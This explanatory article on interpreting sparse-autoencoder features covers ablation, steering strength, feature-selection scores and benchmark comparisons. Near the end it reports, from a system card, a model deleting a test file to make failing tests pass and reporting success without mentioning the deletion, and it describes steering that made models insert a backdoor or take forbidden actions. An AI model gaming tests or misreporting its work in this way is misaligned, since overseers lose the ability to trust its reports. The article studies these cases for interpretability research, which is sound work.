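They tested the code error feature most carefully. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, which could have meant that it detects Python mistakes or spelling mistakes of any kind. But it also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it didn't fire on misspellings in ordinary English. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, where nothing is misspelled. Feature 106 still needs tests on near misses like these, such as a sentence about a gardener hacking at a hedge.

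#### How the researchers rated specificity

Security weaknesses have no simple proxy like the one for Arabic script, so Templeton and colleagues wrote a scoring guide and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well passages matched a feature's description. They used about 1,000 activations per feature and checked some of the ratings by hand.

They published these ratings for four features, which concern the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Strong activations nearly always matched the description, while weak ones often occurred on something related, such as another San Francisco landmark. The researchers chose these four for their simple meanings, so we can't infer from their ratings how specific the three code features are. They also rated randomly chosen features, which were more specific on average than neurons.

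The researchers had more trouble measuring recall, because it's hard to collect texts about an abstract concept without bias.

### Changing one activation

Because the SAE's reconstruction is inexact, the researchers split the activation vector **x** into the reconstruction and the remaining error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and added the error back. If they set feature *i* to a chosen value *c*, most of the terms cancel:

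$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\big(c-f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Setting *c* = 0 ablates the feature. In the steering experiments, the researchers set *c* to a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training text and used that value at every token. They could also make *c* negative, although the encoder never produces a negative activation.

Setting the unsafe code feature to five times its maximum activation made the model write code with two memory-handling faults that the unsteered model avoided. Raising the backdoor feature made it add a backdoor to a program. Raising the code error feature on correct code made it invent an error message.

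Setting the code error feature to a large negative value made the model predict the result that buggy code would have given without the bug. On one prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on the prompt's exact wording.

The unsafe code result is less convincing than the others. Memory-handling faults are common mistakes, and a model with disrupted activations may well make more mistakes of every kind, so the result could come partly from general damage. General damage is a poor explanation for a coherent backdoor with suitable variable names, or for a prediction that leaves out one specific bug. A better test of the unsafe code feature would raise many unrelated features by similar amounts and count how many vulnerabilities each one causes. Templeton and colleagues present individual outputs rather than counts.

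This doesn't mean that Claude 3 Sonnet tends to write insecure code without steering. The researchers warn against inferring such tendencies from a feature's existence, since a model has to represent vulnerabilities to find or avoid them.

### What ablation can show that steering can't

Steering and ablation provide evidence that a feature page can't. Steering shows that a feature's direction *can* produce an effect, often in texts where the feature would be inactive. Ablation shows whether the feature contributed to the output in a text where it did fire, as in the tests of the Arabic feature and Liu and Deng's tests of top tokens.

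How strongly a feature fires is a poor guide to its importance. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active feature and measured the change in the logit of "Sacramento", the right answer, relative to "Albany". The five most important features concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th.

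Across this prompt and one about emotions, the correlation between a feature's activation and its ablation effect was only 0.12. A feature's importance also depends on the question. When the researchers asked about the Lakers' biggest rival instead, the California feature had little effect, because the answer no longer depended on the state. They acknowledge that the Bryant example was somewhat cherry-picked and that on some other prompts the most important features showed no intermediate steps.

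Ablation is usually the gentler intervention, since zero is a feature's normal value on most tokens. Its main weakness is that the model's output may change little if another feature or the SAE's error term carries the same information. So a large effect is good evidence that the model uses the feature in that text, but a small one doesn't prove that the reading is wrong.

### Why strong steering is hard to interpret

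Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time. In ordinary text about a security flaw, several related features would fire together, so a single feature has to be much stronger than usual to make up for the others. This explanation is plausible, but pushing a feature that far puts the model in a state that no ordinary text produces, so an effect seen at five times the feature's observed maximum may not occur at the maximum.

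Fluency suffers too, and the normalisation in later layers is one likely reason. Suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to the residual stream and *q* times as long. The next normalisation shrinks the combined vector to a fixed length, so the original content is multiplied by:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}$$

| Length of steering vector relative to the stream | Original content that remains |
|---|---|
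| 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 10 | 10% |

A very long steering vector therefore overrides the prompt, regardless of what the vector represents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, clamping a feature at 100 times its maximum activation typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

Researchers usually separate the effect of a vector's meaning from the effect of its size by repeating the experiment with other vectors of the same length. Anthropic did this in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, though it used vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts rather than SAE features. It tested whether the model behaved worse when researchers suppressed its representation of being tested. The control vectors came from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving. The researchers limited the strength to 0.1 times the typical length of the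 activations, roughly the most they could use before odd outputs became noticeable. The control vectors had smaller effects than the main vector, or no statistically significant effect.

The 2024 study instead compared steering with a feature to steering with a vector built from a few examples. For seven concepts where the feature had worked, Templeton and colleagues built the vector from one or two examples of the concept, minus examples without it, and tuned its strength by hand. It worked about as well as the feature for two concepts and failed for five, including code errors. So pushing the model in a roughly related direction wasn't enough to get the code error results. But the comparison was informal, and the researchers note that a vector built from more examples might do as well as a feature or better.

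### Features that recognise a word and features that produce it

Steering can also fail when a feature's label is accurate. Arad and colleagues describe a feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on "primary" and whose top tokens are all forms of that word. Moderate steering did nothing useful, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary" and had to continue. Steering worked much better with a feature at layer 22 whose top tokens are forms of "hair". At the right strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's hair, but at a higher strength it only repeated "hair".

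The researchers measured this difference with two scores, both using the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights. The *input score* works as in the Query Lens tests, but with this list. The *output score* uses the neutral opening "In my experience," and compares the model's predictions before and after a strong increase in the feature:

$$S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{normal}},\qquad P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

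Here *p* is the probability of the listed token the model ranks highest, *r* is that token's rank, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. The factor in brackets is close to 1 for a token ranked near the top, so the score is roughly the rise in probability of the highest-ranked listed token. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, while the "hair" feature scored zero on input and 0.81 on output.

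Few of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and features in the layers between scored low on both. Features with two high scores were often awkward to steer with. Steering with one that fired on "contact" made the model write about "lenses", which is again a continuation of the word.

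Feature 106 takes its input after eight of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, around the depth where output scores began to rise in Gemma, so we can't tell from its depth which kind of feature it is. If it mainly recognises the word "hacker", steering might produce words that tend to follow "hacker" rather than the ones at the top of its page.

#### How much better the selected features steer

Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each steered continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random did not significantly change the average. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the count both rise when steering promotes the same 20 tokens.

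A second test avoids much of that problem. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, has a language model rate each text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and how fluently it reads. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that gets zero on any of them, as a string of repeated "hair" tokens does for fluency, scores zero overall.

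| Method, on an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a method trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The researchers report a two- to threefold gain over AxBench's published scores. Compared with their own measurements of unselected features, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that their measurements differ from AxBench's because of the choice of instructions or because the judge is unreliable. Selection also removes concepts whose features score badly, while the other methods apparently had to handle every concept. Prompting still scores far higher.

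### Whether a readable label predicts control

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each, across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they averaged an interpretability score and a steering score over 100 features.

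For the interpretability score, a language model read 15 passages on which a feature fired, wrote a description, and then tried to pick out the activating passages from 14 new ones. Ten of these were random, so a model that picked none would still get about 71% right if the feature fired on none of the ten. The steering score used AxBench's ratings. The researchers tried six strengths for each feature, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and measured its score on five others.

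They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of SAEs is in the same order on both measures, −1 if every pair is in the opposite order, and 0 if there is no relation. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

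The relation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, where about 50 features fired per token and τ was 0.54. It fell to 0.18 at 160 features per token and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs, so the values are rough.

Wang and colleagues compared averages for whole dictionaries, so their figure of 0.30 can't be applied to single features. The relation between features within a dictionary could be stronger or weaker. Their interpretability score also doesn't include logit weights, so the study didn't test whether agreement between a feature's label and its top tokens, as on feature 106's page, predicts steering. The study does suggest that choosing a dictionary for its well-labelled features is a weak way to get good control.

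#### Selecting features by the change in confidence

The researchers then looked for a better way to find features that steer well. They raised one feature at a time and measured how much the model's *token confidence* changed. For the *k* most likely next tokens, with probabilities *p*<sub>j</sub>, this is:

$$C_k=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_j$$

They selected the features with the largest change in either direction. The size of the change doesn't depend on what a feature means, so a feature that raises the wrong words could rank as high as one that raises the right ones.

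The paper treats lower values of *C*<sub>k</sub> as higher confidence, but when *k* is above 1, *C*<sub>k</sub> can rise as the model becomes more confident. For example, *C*<sub>2</sub> is 0.69 when two tokens have 50% probability each, but 2.31 when one has 99% and the other 1%, even though the model is far more confident in the second case. The mistake doesn't affect which features the method selects, because the method ignores the sign of the change.

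| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the values in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, which average about 30%. The method still did best on all three models, but they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which may have inflated its scores. Even the highest score, 0.399, is low on a scale that goes up to 2.

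They also conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the selected features. Their evidence is a τ of −0.07 between interpretability and the *percentage gain* from selection, not the final steering score. An SAE that steered well to begin with has less room for a large percentage gain, so the more interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection, even though they improved no more than the others.

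### Features in system cards

Feature readings now appear in *system cards*, the reports AI companies publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried SAE features as a practical tool for investigating behaviour. The card for Claude Mythos Preview goes further by describing features that were active while the model broke a rule.

In one case from training, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic found that as the model deleted the file, a feature related to knowingly breaking rules fired, as did features related to possibly illegal or harmful actions.

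The card supports its interpretations of the features with the texts that activate them most strongly and the tokens whose logits they change most. This is the same kind of evidence as on feature 106's page and has the same weaknesses. The card reports that the features were active in this case, but it reports no ablation to show whether they influenced the decision. The rule-breaking feature might have contributed to the deletion, or it might have been active only because the text now described a broken rule.

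The investigation also shows why a missing feature is hard to interpret. A different method, which describes activations in sentences, suggested that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded, but the researchers found no SAE feature for this. They trusted the other method because its descriptions mentioned grading at many tokens, and they suspect that their SAEs were too small to have learned such a feature. Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet gives this explanation some support. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even with 34 million features.

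Other summaries of the Mythos Preview card mention similar features. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* lists features for concealment and strategic manipulation. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial guide to the card, describes a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that fired as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Because it fired on words such as "dishonest", it may reveal little beyond what the model had already written.

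The guide also describes steering experiments on features for wrongdoing. Raising these features moderately made the model more likely to take a forbidden action, but raising them further made it refuse, apparently because the negative associations became too strong. An experiment at a single strength could therefore have suggested either that the features encourage wrongdoing or that they prevent it, depending on the strength chosen.
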